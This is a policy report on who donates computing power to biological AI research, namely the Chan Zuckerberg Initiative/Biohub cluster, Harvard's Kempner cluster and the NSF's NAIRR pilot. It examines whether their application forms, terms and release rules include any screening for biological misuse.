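# Philanthropic clusters and donated cloud credits for biological AI: who provides the computing, and whether anyone screens for misuse

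## Who gives biologists computing power, and where a misuse check could sit

A biological AI model is an AI system trained mainly on biological data, such as protein sequences, genomes or measurements of cells. The term excludes general chatbots, which learn mostly from text, even when people ask them about biology. Researchers use biological AI models to predict the shape of a protein, estimate what a mutation does, or design molecules that do not occur in nature. Training a large model can take weeks or months on many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, and few university laboratories own enough of them. Philanthropic foundations, technology companies and government programmes therefore often pay for the machines that academic biologists train on.

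Some of these models could also help someone who wanted to cause harm. Donors could screen for misuse because they decide which projects go ahead before the models exist. Whether they do depends on the programme and on the rules that bind the applicant, and outsiders can learn only what the donor publishes.

### Three forms of donated computing

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, announced in September 2023 that it would pay for a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs for non-profit life science. Its announcement, *Chan Zuckerberg Science To Build AI GPU Cluster To Model Cell Systems*, described computing on this scale as "cost prohibitive" for many organisations, especially academic ones. CZI has an interest in justifying its own gift, but other sources agree. The *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) compared high-performance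 computing at more than 50 institutions with that of national laboratories and industry, and found the university systems comparatively under-resourced. David Baker, who directs the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, said in 2024 that academics struggle to keep up with industry.

However, *Resource Democratization*, a survey with more than 500 responses from AI researchers, found more worry about talent and data than about computing, and few differences between academia and industry. But its respondents were AI researchers in general, and plenty of AI research needs no large training run. The shortage of computing probably most affects groups that want to train a big model from scratch, which also have the most reason to approach a donor.

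Donated computing comes in three forms. In one, a foundation buys or rents a cluster (a set of linked computers that can work on a single task) and lends out time on it. CZI paid for its equipment through its network of research institutes, the CZ Biohub Network, whose computing staff were to design and set up the system. The same group of organisations therefore chooses the projects, writes the terms and runs the cluster.

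With cloud credits, a company instead gives the researcher a prepaid balance that can be spent only on its own computing or AI services. The researcher then uses those services much like any other customer. The company both donates the computing and operates it, but the staff who award credits may not be the staff who run the data centre.

A public allocation is a grant of computer time rather than money. The main American example is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation has led since January 2024. The Institute for Protein Design's *IPD scientists will pilot new National AI Research Resource* (2024) describes an award of time at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, until October 2024, to train models for protein and antibody design. Different bodies can choose the projects and run the computer, so the reviewers may never see the computer's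 records, and its operators may know little about the proposal.

### Dual-use research and dual-use screening

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results somebody could also use to cause harm. For example, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used protein language models, which learn statistical patterns in protein sequences, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models helped them predict how well variants of the virus would spread and escape immunity, and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. A vaccine maker wants such a prediction so that the vaccine still works against the next variant, but someone who wanted the vaccine to fail would also be interested in it. Because the model is the same in both cases, anyone checking for misuse has to look at the people, the purpose, the data and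 the terms of access.

The size of the danger is still disputed. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that the biological AI tools then available could help design simple molecules but could not design a new virus, partly because researchers had too little data linking viral sequences to viral behaviour. Its committee also pointed out that a weapon requires laboratory testing and production, which no model replaces. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues described rapid progress in the field but still listed as an open question whether an openly released model gives an adversary anything that published sequences and search tools do not already offer.

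Dual-use screening means checking whether a piece of work could help someone cause biological harm before a donor supports it or a developer releases a model. Confirming an applicant's university post, or asking for a paragraph on ethics or patient privacy, does not count unless somebody also considers biological misuse.

### Six points at which someone could check

A project has six points where a misuse check could take place, from the researcher's application to the years after the model's release. Different people can see the relevant facts at different points.

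| Point | What a checker would look at | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Identity, employer, past work | The donor; a cloud company, through its account records |
| The proposal | The model's purpose, expected abilities and planned safeguards | The donor and its reviewers |
| The training data | Whether the set includes sensitive material, such as genomes of human viruses | The developer; the data's supplier; the donor, as far as the applicant describes it |
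| The training run | Number of chips, hours, pattern of activity | The operator of the machine, mostly from outside |
| The release | Test results; whether the weights will be open | The developer beforehand, everyone afterwards |
| Later use | Who runs the model, and for what | The developer, if it hosts the model itself; nobody reliably, once the weights are open |

Checking the applicant is the easiest of these. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how computing companies could support AI regulation, found that these companies already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, though customers can fake much of this. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed a more formal version, similar to banks' identity checks. Checking identity would help only modestly with donated computing, because most applicants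 are university scientists who would pass whatever they planned to train.

The proposal contains much more information about intent, and the donor reads it before committing anything. Chan and colleagues divide responsibility for biosecurity so that funders control the start of research, and they want funders to make support conditional on a biosecurity review. They concede that enforcement is uneven and that worrying research overlaps with ordinary medicine. They want cloud companies to enforce access limits and monitor for misuse. A company that gives away credits is both funder and cloud provider, so it has both sets of responsibilities. Even a careful reading of the proposal has a limit, because the plan it describes can change after the award.

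Training data is harder for a donor to inspect. Some developers already exclude chosen material from their training sets. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes replacing these separate decisions with a shared classification of the riskiest kinds of data, plus technical and legal controls on that small part. The data supplier could then run its own check before the developer received the data. Exclusion is not a complete safeguard, however. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses known to infect humans, but Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later gave the model a modest version of the missing ability through further training.

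During a training run, cloud companies know which hardware a customer has booked and for how long, and they track power use and network traffic to keep the service running, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. From this they can probably tell large-scale training apart from other work. In one research dataset, software that sorted AI jobs by type of model was right 95% of the time, but according to the study, real data centres are messier and a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. Cloud services are designed so that the companies normally cannot inspect a customer's code or training data. An operator with only this information could see that 96 chips had run at full capacity for a month without knowing whether they were training a model on proteins, weather records or text.

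A possible way round this, discussed in the same study, is hardware that could let a customer prove a fact about a training run, such as what kind of data went in, without showing the operator anything else. NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, already builds a protected mode for confidential work into its H100 chip, but a usable proof about training data would take further development. The study is also about very large general-purpose models from big companies, and it recommends leaving smaller customers alone, which would nearly always include a university biology group. A foundation that runs its own cluster may be freer than a commercial cloud to look at what users are doing, but whether it does so depends on its own policy.

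Release is the last point at which a misuse check can be enforced. If the developer publishes open weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model's trained parameters. Chan and colleagues stress that monitoring, output filtering and withdrawal of access then stop working, because they all require the developer to control the model. A donor can influence this choice only by writing conditions into the grant before awarding it. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers, it can log users' requests and cut off users whose requests seem worrying. With open weights, the next people able to notice a problem may be the companies that make DNA to order, but they see the sequence a customer wants, which may not reveal where the design came from.

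### How much training a grant buys

Grants differ enormously in size and are usually compared by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which can be estimated with a single multiplication.

Training compute = number of GPUs × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number formats common in AI training. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic, and the chip runs at half that speed without it (NVIDIA, 2024). Ordinary training does not use the shortcut, so the right figure is about 990 trillion, or 9.9e14 (9.9 × 10^14). Chips also run below their peak in practice because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The results below assume 40% of peak, which suits a well-tuned run; at 20%, they would all halve.

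Running 96 GPUs, the smallest grant on the CZI cluster, for a year of about 31.5 million seconds gives 96 × 9.9e14 × 0.4 × 3.15e7, or roughly 1.2e24 FLOP. The table compares this with a month on 32 GPUs, the scale of a grant on NVIDIA's DGX system through the NAIRR pilot, and with $20,000 in cloud credits.

| Grant | GPU-hours | Training compute | Value at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 GPUs for a year | 841,000 | 1.2e24 FLOP | $2.5 million |
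| 32 GPUs for 30 days | 23,000 | 3.3e22 FLOP | $69,000 |
| $20,000 in credits | 6,700 | 9.5e21 FLOP | $20,000 |

The $3 price is a round number within a range of market prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports mid-October 2026 prices of $2.74 for completed rentals from specialist cloud companies and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates. At those prices, $20,000 buys between 8.1e21 and 1.0e22 FLOP. Individual deals vary more than that, and two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity, according to Dina's *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (2026). One-year H100 contracts also rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Such a rise reduces the computing a fixed-dollar credit can buy but doesn't affect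 a grant of GPUs.

The largest grant provides about 126 times as much computing as the smallest, a gap far too wide for this uncertainty to close. The gap matters for any rule that depends on size. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 1e23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The 96 GPUs would pass that threshold in about a month, while the $20,000 in credits would provide less than a tenth of it. These totals are upper limits on the computing behind any one model. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats rented chips multiplied by time as a "compute budget", which the user may use for one model or split among many, and failed runs and early experiments come out of the same budget. A small total doesn't prove safety, because further training of an existing open model usually takes far less computing than building one from scratch.

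### What the public record can establish

Most of what outsiders know about these programmes comes from calls for applications, forms, terms of use and announcements of awards. A call for applications shows what applicants must answer, but not what reviewers discuss in private, whether a programme officer ever sends a worrying proposal to a biosecurity specialist, or whether the applicant's own university has already examined the project. A call with no question about misuse therefore shows only that the donor did not ask applicants about it in that document, at that date, and does not prove that no one screens.

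A question about misuse on a form also does not prove that a qualified person reads the answers, or that anyone has ever been refused a grant because of a bad answer. Lists of awards help little because they omit rejected proposals and the reasons for rejection. The Institute for Protein Design announced its NAIRR award with the project's title, the computing centre and the end date, and affirmed its own tradition of "responsible and open science". These details do not show whether a reviewer raised the subject of misuse.

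## What the Chan Zuckerberg cluster and other foundation clusters ask of applicants

CZI's 2025 call for projects offered outsiders time on its cluster. CZI published the eligibility rules, the fields on the application form, the selection criteria and the agreement that each applicant's university had to sign. None of these contains a question or rule about pathogens, biosecurity or dual-use research. But CZI kept two powers that its staff could have used to check for misuse once a project had started. Grantees needed its approval before releasing their work, and it could require them to report what data they were training on.

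### From 1,000 GPUs to a planned 10,000

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) intended the cluster mainly for models of human cells. Its September 2023 announcement named some of the data the project would use, including CELLxGENE, a collection of measurements from more than 50 million cells, and OpenCell, an atlas of where proteins sit inside cells and how they interact. Biohub's notice about a magazine award, *CZI’s AI Computing System Honored as a ‘World Changing Idea’*, also lists cell images from the Human Protein Atlas and genetic data from the 1,000 Genomes Project, which catalogued human genetic variation. None of these is a collection of pathogen data, which may be why the later call had no biosecurity question. Cell models still raise dual-use questions. One of Priscilla Chan's examples in 2023 was a model that predicts how an immune cell responds to an infection, and someone trying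 to make an infection worse might want the same prediction.

The cluster had 1,024 NVIDIA H100 GPUs by January 2025, according to the call from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), *Accelerating and Scaling Biological Sciences With AI* (2025). It ran in the cloud of CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, so CZI seems to have ended up sharing the operator's role with CoreWeave, although that role was originally meant for the Biohub Network's staff. CoreWeave's service managed the software that distributes jobs across the machines, while researchers' programs ran directly on the hardware. CZI and CoreWeave may each have seen part of what a grantee was doing, and how much CoreWeave could inspect would depend on its contract with CZI.

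In November 2025 Zuckerberg and Chan combined their scientific teams under the name Biohub, and Biohub (2025) announced that it would expand its computing tenfold, to 10,000 GPUs by 2028. The staff of EvolutionaryScale, a company that built large AI models for biology, joined Biohub at the same time, and its chief scientist, Alex Rives, became head of science. A companion statement, *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology*, contains a general pledge to develop powerful AI systems responsibly but describes no procedure for doing so.

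A year later, there appears to be no public figure for how many of the 10,000 GPUs are running. In April 2026 Biohub (2026) committed $500 million over five years to the Virtual Biology Initiative, which aims to produce open data for models of the cell. Biohub said it would contribute large-scale computing and named NVIDIA as a technology partner, but it didn't say how many chips would be involved. The effort grew to $1.8 billion in October, when the US Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several companies joined. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) says the deal includes access to the Energy Department's supercomputers, which are separate from Biohub's own expansion. A count of GPUs would be only a loose measure of progress, because newer chips do far more work than the H100s in the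 original cluster.

Biohub also has not said how much of the larger cluster outsiders will get to use. In November 2025 it promised to share its datasets and models with other scientists, but that does not give them access to the computers. If Biohub keeps most of the new capacity for its own researchers, its internal safety review will matter more than anything it asks of grant applicants.

### How the 2025 call worked

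CZI opened the call on 9 January 2025 and planned to collect applications once a month, starting six days later. It expected to accept them until 18 June but warned that it would close the portal as soon as it had given out all the available time. CZI closed the portal on 12 May, five weeks early. Demand probably exceeded supply, although CZI had reserved the right to stop at any time for any reason.

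Only US non-profit organisations could apply, including universities, hospitals and government agencies. A project could have up to four lead scientists, each of whom had to hold a faculty post or an equivalent independent position. CZI gave awards to institutions rather than individuals, and it barred its own employees and those of Meta, Zuckerberg's company. None of these rules concerns the model.

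Successful applicants received up to a year of computer time but no money. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative required each project to use at least 96 GPUs during its main training phase, and applicants had to state how many GPUs they would need at each stage and for how long. A project that began with small experiments would therefore use less total computer time than 96 GPUs running for a full year, and one that grew past the minimum could use more.

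The 96-GPU minimum also kept the number of projects low. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs can hold at most ten projects of that size at once, and CZI was using the same cluster to develop its own cell models. With so few awards, having a biosecurity specialist read every shortlisted proposal would have taken little effort.

Applicants answered two yes-or-no questions before the rest of the form opened: whether the project could scale to 96 GPUs, and whether it supported CZI's research on virtual cells (AI models that simulate how cells behave) or its broader mission against disease.

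| Part of the application | What the applicant supplied | What someone checking for misuse could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Two yes-or-no answers and up to 100 words on fit with CZI's mission | The stated purpose |
| People and institution | Names, posts, researcher ID numbers, tax number and CVs of up to five pages | Who the applicants are and what they have worked on |
| Project details | A one-sentence purpose, a 250-word abstract, milestones, software needs and links to any existing code | What the model is for and what it builds on |
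| Training data | A description of up to 250 words and several yes-or-no answers | Whether the data are sensitive, if the description is specific enough |
| Proposal | Up to 1,500 words on significance, aims, methods, outcomes and computing needs | The abilities the team expects the model to have |
| University sign-off | A signed agreement to CZI's policies | That the university accepts the terms |

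A specialist could have learned a lot from these answers, but nothing in the form prompted applicants to discuss harm. The closest instructions were to describe possible pitfalls and how they would deal with them, and to say what further research might follow from the project. Both belong to the scientific part of the proposal, where most people would write about a failed training run or the experiment they would like to do next.

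Outside experts then reviewed the applications for scientific merit, and CZI staff made the final decisions in consultation with scientific advisers. The three published criteria were the importance of the science, including its fit with CZI's mission; the team's expertise and capacity; and how much the team could give to and gain from a collaborative network. Reviewers had no obvious place to record any dangers they spotted.

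However, CZI kept the sole right to turn down any application and gave rejected applicants no feedback. Its staff could have refused a project over concerns about misuse without the applicant or anyone else learning the reason.

### The questions about data

Training data are often the best early clue to what a biological AI model will be able to do. CZI asked applicants to describe their datasets in up to 250 words, including their size and storage location. It also asked whether the project involved confidential or personal data, whether any restrictions applied to the data, and how many terabytes of storage the project would need.

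Under its privacy rules, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) did not support models trained on protected health information, and any human data had to be public or stripped of identifying details. CZI asked about protected health information on its application form. It could have added a similar question about the genomes of human viruses, even if the answer led only to a closer look rather than a refusal.

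As the form stood, a team planning to train on viral genomes would have had to describe the dataset, but not to say that it was sensitive. The team could also have truthfully answered no to the question about restrictions, because anyone can download many viral genomes from public databases. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to recognise the dataset's name and decide, unprompted, that it mattered.

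The ethics clause in the call covers the use of animals, the treatment of human subjects and tissue donors, and informed consent. It cites NIH policies as good models, but only for those procedures. Universities also signed the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's four-page *Institutional Approval Form* (2025), which has a research integrity section on fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. The form required a university to tell CZI when it opened and closed an investigation into such misconduct on a CZI-supported project, but did not require it to report biosecurity concerns.

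When CZI wrote the call, funders already had a published example of how to ask about misuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, had drawn up the *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), a set of commitments for organisations that fund bioscience. The compact suggests, among other steps, a biosecurity review before funding for proposals that involve or could produce highly transmissible and virulent agents. Reviewers would look for dual-use potential and for information that could be dangerous to publish, including in research done entirely on computers. Most virtual cell projects would probably pass such a review in a few minutes, while a model trained to predict which mutations help a virus spread would take longer.

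### Open release, with CZI's approval

CZI required grantees to commit to sharing their code and model weights, and to post each paper publicly no later than when they first submitted it to a journal. New code normally had to carry a permissive licence, which lets almost anyone reuse and alter it. CZI could also distribute the models through its own public repositories. These terms let other scientists verify and build on work that donated computing made possible. But they also commit grantees to open weights, so a misuse check just before release is more important than in a programme that lets grantees keep their weights private.

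The call did provide for a check at that point, since grantees needed approval from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) for all releases. Its staff were to consider both the law and CZI's "responsible AI development guidelines". The clause amounts to dual-use screening only if those guidelines cover biological misuse, and not just matters such as privacy, bias and documentation. If they do, CZI could enforce the screening by withholding approval.

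CZI does not appear to have published the development guidelines. Its public *Guidelines on the Use of Generative AI Tools in Grant Applications* instead covers how applicants and reviewers may use AI to write and assess proposals. The development guidelines may not have existed when the call opened. The agreement that universities signed refers to "any applicable responsible AI guidelines or code of conduct", wording that would make sense even if CZI had not yet written any.

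The two documents also differ on what needed approval. The call covers "all releases", though under a heading about software code. The university agreement applies the rule to newly developed code and puts models in a wider category, defined separately. On a narrow reading of the agreement, a grantee could have published weights without CZI's approval. CZI probably did not intend this, since it planned to host grantees' models itself and would have had to handle the weights anyway. But a misuse check would most need to cover weights, and the agreement, which is the binding document, is less clear than the call about whether releasing them needed approval.

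The check is also weaker for code because grantees had to develop it in public throughout the project, on a site that CZI would host. Outsiders might have been able to read and copy the training code months before anyone reviewed a formal release. Weights are easier to hold back, because a team can finish training and test the model before publishing them.

A grantee who became worried about a model had some ways to avoid full openness. CZI allowed rare exceptions to its sharing policies where sharing was impossible or would be counterproductive to the project. Danger to the public was not a listed reason, although CZI's staff might well have accepted it. CZI could also recommend a different licence that supported "responsible, open scientific research". Such a licence can forbid harmful uses and give the developer grounds to sue, but someone who has already downloaded the weights can ignore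 it. For datasets, the university agreement allows protection or controlled access where material needs it, and the laws it cites there concern privacy.

### What CZI could learn during training

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative allowed grantees reasonable flexibility in how they used their time on the cluster, but it could require regular technical updates on how a model was developing and which datasets the team was using to train it. Teams also had to attend regular meetings and submit a final technical report within a month of finishing.

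If a team had applied to train on human cell data and later added a large set of viral sequences, an accurate update would have shown the change in time to stop the run. CZI could have done so because it controlled access to the cluster.

But CZI said it wanted the information to support and monitor work on the cluster, maintain the cluster properly and comply with the law. Under the call, CZI "may" require the updates but does not have to. Grantees must also follow privacy and security requirements so that use of the cluster is "safe and compliant", though "security" here most likely refers to protecting data and computers. A staff member could still have used any of these powers to raise a biosecurity concern, but the documents do not show whether anyone had the job of looking for one.

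### Which projects received time

Knowing which projects received time might have helped to answer this, but there appears to be no public list of them. If the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) had supported a model of viral evolution, for example, the model's published release would show whether the team had tested for misuse or left out sensitive data. The terms of the call allowed CZI to publish the proposals it selected but kept the others confidential, apart from brief summaries and overall figures.

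Grantees did have to acknowledge CZI's support in their papers, so in principle someone could find the projects by searching for acknowledgements, but this is difficult in practice. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, lists CZI as a supporter of two contributors, along with 18 other sources that include drug companies, government agencies and university funds. It does not specify whether CZI gave them cash, cluster time or something else. CZI funds a lot of biology, and most of the papers that mention it probably have nothing to do with the 2025 call.

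### What Biohub has asked for since

CZI wrote the call almost two years ago, and its successor, Biohub, has since published terms that do address misuse. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), last updated in May, bars people from using its services for research related to biological or chemical weapons, or to identify or reconstruct "sequences of concern", meaning genetic sequences that could contribute to the harm a pathogen or toxin causes. It also prohibits breaking biosecurity standards or trying to get around safety filters. Biohub reserves the right to monitor use and can suspend anyone who violates the policy.

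Biohub also restricts certain keywords and sequences on its online platform. A scientist with a legitimate reason to work with them can fill in Biohub's *Request for Research Access* and wait up to 30 days for approval. This is a form of managed access, in which most users get the ordinary tools and the few who want to work with sensitive biology can get more after Biohub reviews them individually.

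It is unclear whether any of this applies to people training models on the cluster. The Biohub policy covers models, datasets, platforms and "other Services", and describes them as ways for scientists to access finished models and the data behind them. It does not name the cluster, and even if it does cover it, the platform's filters would help little because they act on what a user enters into an existing tool. A person training a new model supplies a whole dataset and decides what the model will learn from it. To check that, someone would have to examine the dataset before the run, or at least ask about it.

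Biohub does not appear to have held another call for outside projects on the cluster. The nearest comparison is a call for cash grants that it opened in June 2026, for better ways to freeze biological samples for a type of electron microscopy. The ethics clause in Biohub's *Accelerating Cryo-ET Through Improved Vitrification and Monitoring RFA* again covers animals, human subjects and tissue donors, and the call has no dual-use clause. It excludes equipment for preparing samples that need more than a moderate level of laboratory containment, but lists this among technical limits without mentioning security. The lack of a dual-use clause matters less here, because a new freezing method has fewer obvious harmful uses than a model that designs proteins.

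Before making an award under the 2026 call, Biohub reviews every application for compliance with US sanctions, export controls and anti-corruption law, a check that the cluster call lacked. Part of the reason is probably that the 2026 call was open to applicants from any country, while CZI had limited cluster time to American institutions. These laws deal with who receives support and what crosses a border, so the review does not assess whether a published model could help an attacker. But Biohub already has a stage between scientific review and the award at which staff can stop a project for reasons other than its quality, and a misuse check for future computing grants could go there.

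### Harvard's Kempner cluster and other foundation machines

Other philanthropies pay for computers that biologists use. The Novo Nordisk Foundation helped fund Gefion, a Danish supercomputer, and the Simons Foundation supports computational scientists at its Flatiron Institute in New York. Each has its own terms of access, which CZI's documents do not cover.

A closer comparison is the Kempner Institute at Harvard University, which studies intelligence in people, animals and machines. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation established it, according to the acknowledgements in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, so it is not fully independent of CZI. The institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* describes a machine with 424 H200 GPUs, 384 H100s, 144 older A100s and 192 GPUs of another type, due to be fully online in spring 2026. The total of 1,144 GPUs is slightly more than CZI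 had in 2025. Biomedical research shares them with other fields, including machine learning, neuroscience and robotics.

The Kempner Institute's 2026 accelerator awards offered Harvard faculty up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, for research that fits the institute's mission. As with the CZI grants, recipients get computer time rather than money. The largest possible award is about 46,000 GPU-hours, roughly a twentieth of what 96 GPUs provide in a year. It is unclear whether the institute or the university also checks projects for misuse.

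The two programmes suit very different projects. CZI's minimum shut out anyone who wanted a few GPUs for a week, while Kempner's maximum is too small for the kind of model CZI hoped to support. Smaller awards are not necessarily safer, since a team at Harvard could use 64 GPUs to further train an open model such as Evo 2. A reviewer deciding which projects to examine more closely would learn more from the starting model and the new data than from the number of GPUs.

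## What the National AI Research Resource pilot asks, and which biology projects it has supported

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot gives American researchers time on government, university and company computers. Applicants must declare any export-controlled code or health data and, for some machines, the citizenship of team members. Neither the instructions for the first call, in 2024, nor the guidance that staff gave applicants in January 2026 contains a question about dual-use research. However, the pilot publishes the title and abstract of every project it supports, so outsiders can look for worrying projects, which they can't do with the CZI cluster.

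### How a three-page request becomes computer time

The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the pilot, but other organisations run the equipment. Universities contribute time on supercomputers that NSF paid for, Department of Energy laboratories contribute time on their own, and companies give cloud credits, software and access to their AI models. In spring 2026 the NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* page listed 14 federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profits as partners. The agencies include NIH and the Food and Drug Administration, so the partnership has people who could judge whether a biology project is dangerous, but it is unclear whether anyone consults them about individual requests.

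The public machines are large enough for serious training runs. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five university systems with a total of 1,360 H100-class GPUs, compared with 1,024 in the CZI cluster in 2025. Other research programmes share some of these machines, so NAIRR projects get only part of the total. In 2024 the pilot set no upper limit on what a team could request, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but teams had to justify the amount.

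Ordinary requests are probably much smaller than a CZI grant. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) shows applicants a sample request, rated excellent, for 50,000 GPU-hours plus time on another kind of chip. Those GPU-hours are about 6% of what CZI's minimum of 96 GPUs provides in a year.

A team can submit a research request of up to three pages at any time, and reviewers assess requests about once a month. At least two people read each request, and the exact number depends on its size and complexity. If they approve it, a committee with a representative from every resource provider matches the project to a machine, and may change the amount of computing or suggest a different machine. The team hears back within three months, spends one to three weeks getting set up, and has up to 12 months to use its computing time.

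In the first round, staff from several participating sites read the requests. The pilot now recruits volunteers to do much of this work. Both groups may be good at judging whether a training plan will run, but the public description of the process doesn't require any reviewer to have biosecurity expertise.

The matching committee gives the owner of each machine a chance to object. But applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their requests hidden from the pilot's non-government partners. This option is probably meant to protect unpublished ideas from companies that might compete with the applicants. It also means a company's biosecurity staff might never see a request that would have concerned them.

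Teams that want to try out a machine can apply faster by requesting a start-up project, which lasts up to three months on one resource. They fill in an online form and may attach a single page, and reviewers decide within two weeks. The pilot caps computing at a level too low to train a very large model from scratch, but teams can still further train an existing open one. Reviewers also learn less about a team's plans from a start-up request.

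The pilot gives no money, so in 2024 it expected researchers to already have funding for their work. The existing funder may therefore have checked the project under the federal rules on dual-use research. NAIRR reviewers might reasonably assume that it had, especially if it was a federal agency. The January 2026 guidance tells applicants to name their funding and cite any earlier peer review, but it doesn't tell them to report a biosecurity review.

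### From 35 projects to a five-year operator

A federal task force began planning the resource in 2020. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told NSF to lead a pilot, and the first call opened in January 2024. On 6 May that year, NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects, 27 on NSF-funded systems and eight on Energy Department machines. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* quotes NSF's director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, as saying that 50 projects had received positive reviews but the pilot could not support them all.

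NSF opened a second call on the same day. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies and non-profits that had joined (Dillon, 2024, *National AI Researchers Have the Chance to Access San Diego Supercomputer Center*). Biologists could now apply for commercial cloud computing and language models as well as time on public supercomputers.

In its first 18 months, the pilot connected more than 400 research teams and educators to computing and other resources, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). About two years after the launch, NVIDIA put the number of projects at more than 700, and in September 2026 NSF put it at more than 800. Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives a figure of about 900, but that includes educators, so teaching probably accounts for some of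 the difference.

The pilot's original authorisation ran until January 2026, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article by Granted, a company that sells help with grant applications. The pilot kept accepting requests after that date. On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had given it $35 million over five years to set up and run a NAIRR Operations Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner.

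NSF will review the operator's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five if money is available, so "permanent" overstates the commitment. The award averages $7 million a year and pays for coordination, a single website, training and user support. NSF does not let the operator spend it on the computers researchers use for their projects, so the pilot still depends on agencies and companies for those.

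The new operator has some power over screening. NSF made it responsible for setting "appropriate security requirements" for users, partners and resources, and wanted its leaders to have experience in cybersecurity and research security. Research security usually means protecting research from theft and foreign interference. NSF did not mention biological misuse in its list of duties, although the operator could decide to cover it in its security requirements.

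The operator must submit a plan for handling allocations within 12 months of the award, or by around September 2027. In the meantime, separate teams handle requests and reviews. The plan would be a natural place to add a question about misuse, because the operator will have to describe the whole application process anyway and NSF must approve any changes to how the service runs.

### What applicants had to answer in 2024 and 2026

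NSF used the NAIRR Pilot's first call mainly to attract research on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including ways to test AI systems, control bias, resist attacks and make models meet safety guarantees. Projects in other fields, including healthcare, could also apply but had lower priority. Studying safety could therefore help a team win computing time, but a protein-design team did not have to show that its own model would be safe.

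By May 2024 the pilot was inviting a wider range of projects. The call reproduced on the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page includes cancer treatment, individual health and open-source foundation models (large models that other researchers can adapt to many tasks). It also includes training scholars in the responsible use of AI, but only as a kind of project the pilot might support. The 2026 list no longer names health as a separate area, though AI for scientific discovery covers most of the biology projects researchers would want to propose.

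The criteria have barely changed. In both years reviewers were to consider how well a project fits the pilot's focus areas, whether it is ready to start and needs the pilot's resources, whether the technical approach is feasible, whether the team has enough experience, and whether the estimate of the computing it needs is sound.

| Subject | First call, January 2024 | Guidance, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
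| Main focus | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Scientific discovery, automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools and training |
| Length of project | Up to 6 months | Up to 12 months |
| Who reviews | Staff from participating sites | At least two peer reviewers, then a committee of resource providers |
| Restrictions to declare | Export-controlled code, military-technology rules, proprietary data, health information | The same |
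| Citizenship | For team members who need accounts | For some restricted federal facilities |
| Results | Must be open and publishable | Must be openly available |
| Dual-use research | No question | No question |

The 2026 column comes from a presentation that summarises the official instructions, so the full instructions could contain more. But the presentation covers each part of the proposal, including the restrictions applicants must declare, so it would probably have included a new biosecurity question.

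Applicants declare any restrictions in the section on support, where they also say how much help they will need from a provider's staff. In 2024 the NAIRR Pilot asked teams with restrictions to explain any security, privacy and access issues. The answers help the pilot avoid putting a hospital's patient records on a machine without the right protections. They could occasionally reveal a dangerous project, because US export controls cover some technology connected with pathogens. But those controls generally don't apply to published information, so a team training a model on viral genomes from a public database would normally have nothing to declare.

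Citizenship matters because some federal facilities restrict who can have an account. The pilot also requires an institutional email address and a list of team members, which makes it hard for an outsider to gain access under a false name.

Applicants get roughly one page for the science and another for the computing, and Dahan and colleagues warn them not to write as if they were applying for a research grant. Michael and Middelkoop advise them to think of the reviewer as "effectively grading a math problem", in which every step from the experiments to the final number of GPU-hours must make sense. Reviewers who grade this way will learn a good deal about how a team plans to train its model, but they might still have little sense of what the finished model could do.

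In 2024 applicants had to say which public datasets they needed and how they would use them, and the 2026 guidance also tells them to list datasets and models. A reviewer could spot a set of human virus genomes in the proposal, but as with the CZI form, it would be up to the reviewer to recognise the data and decide that it mattered.

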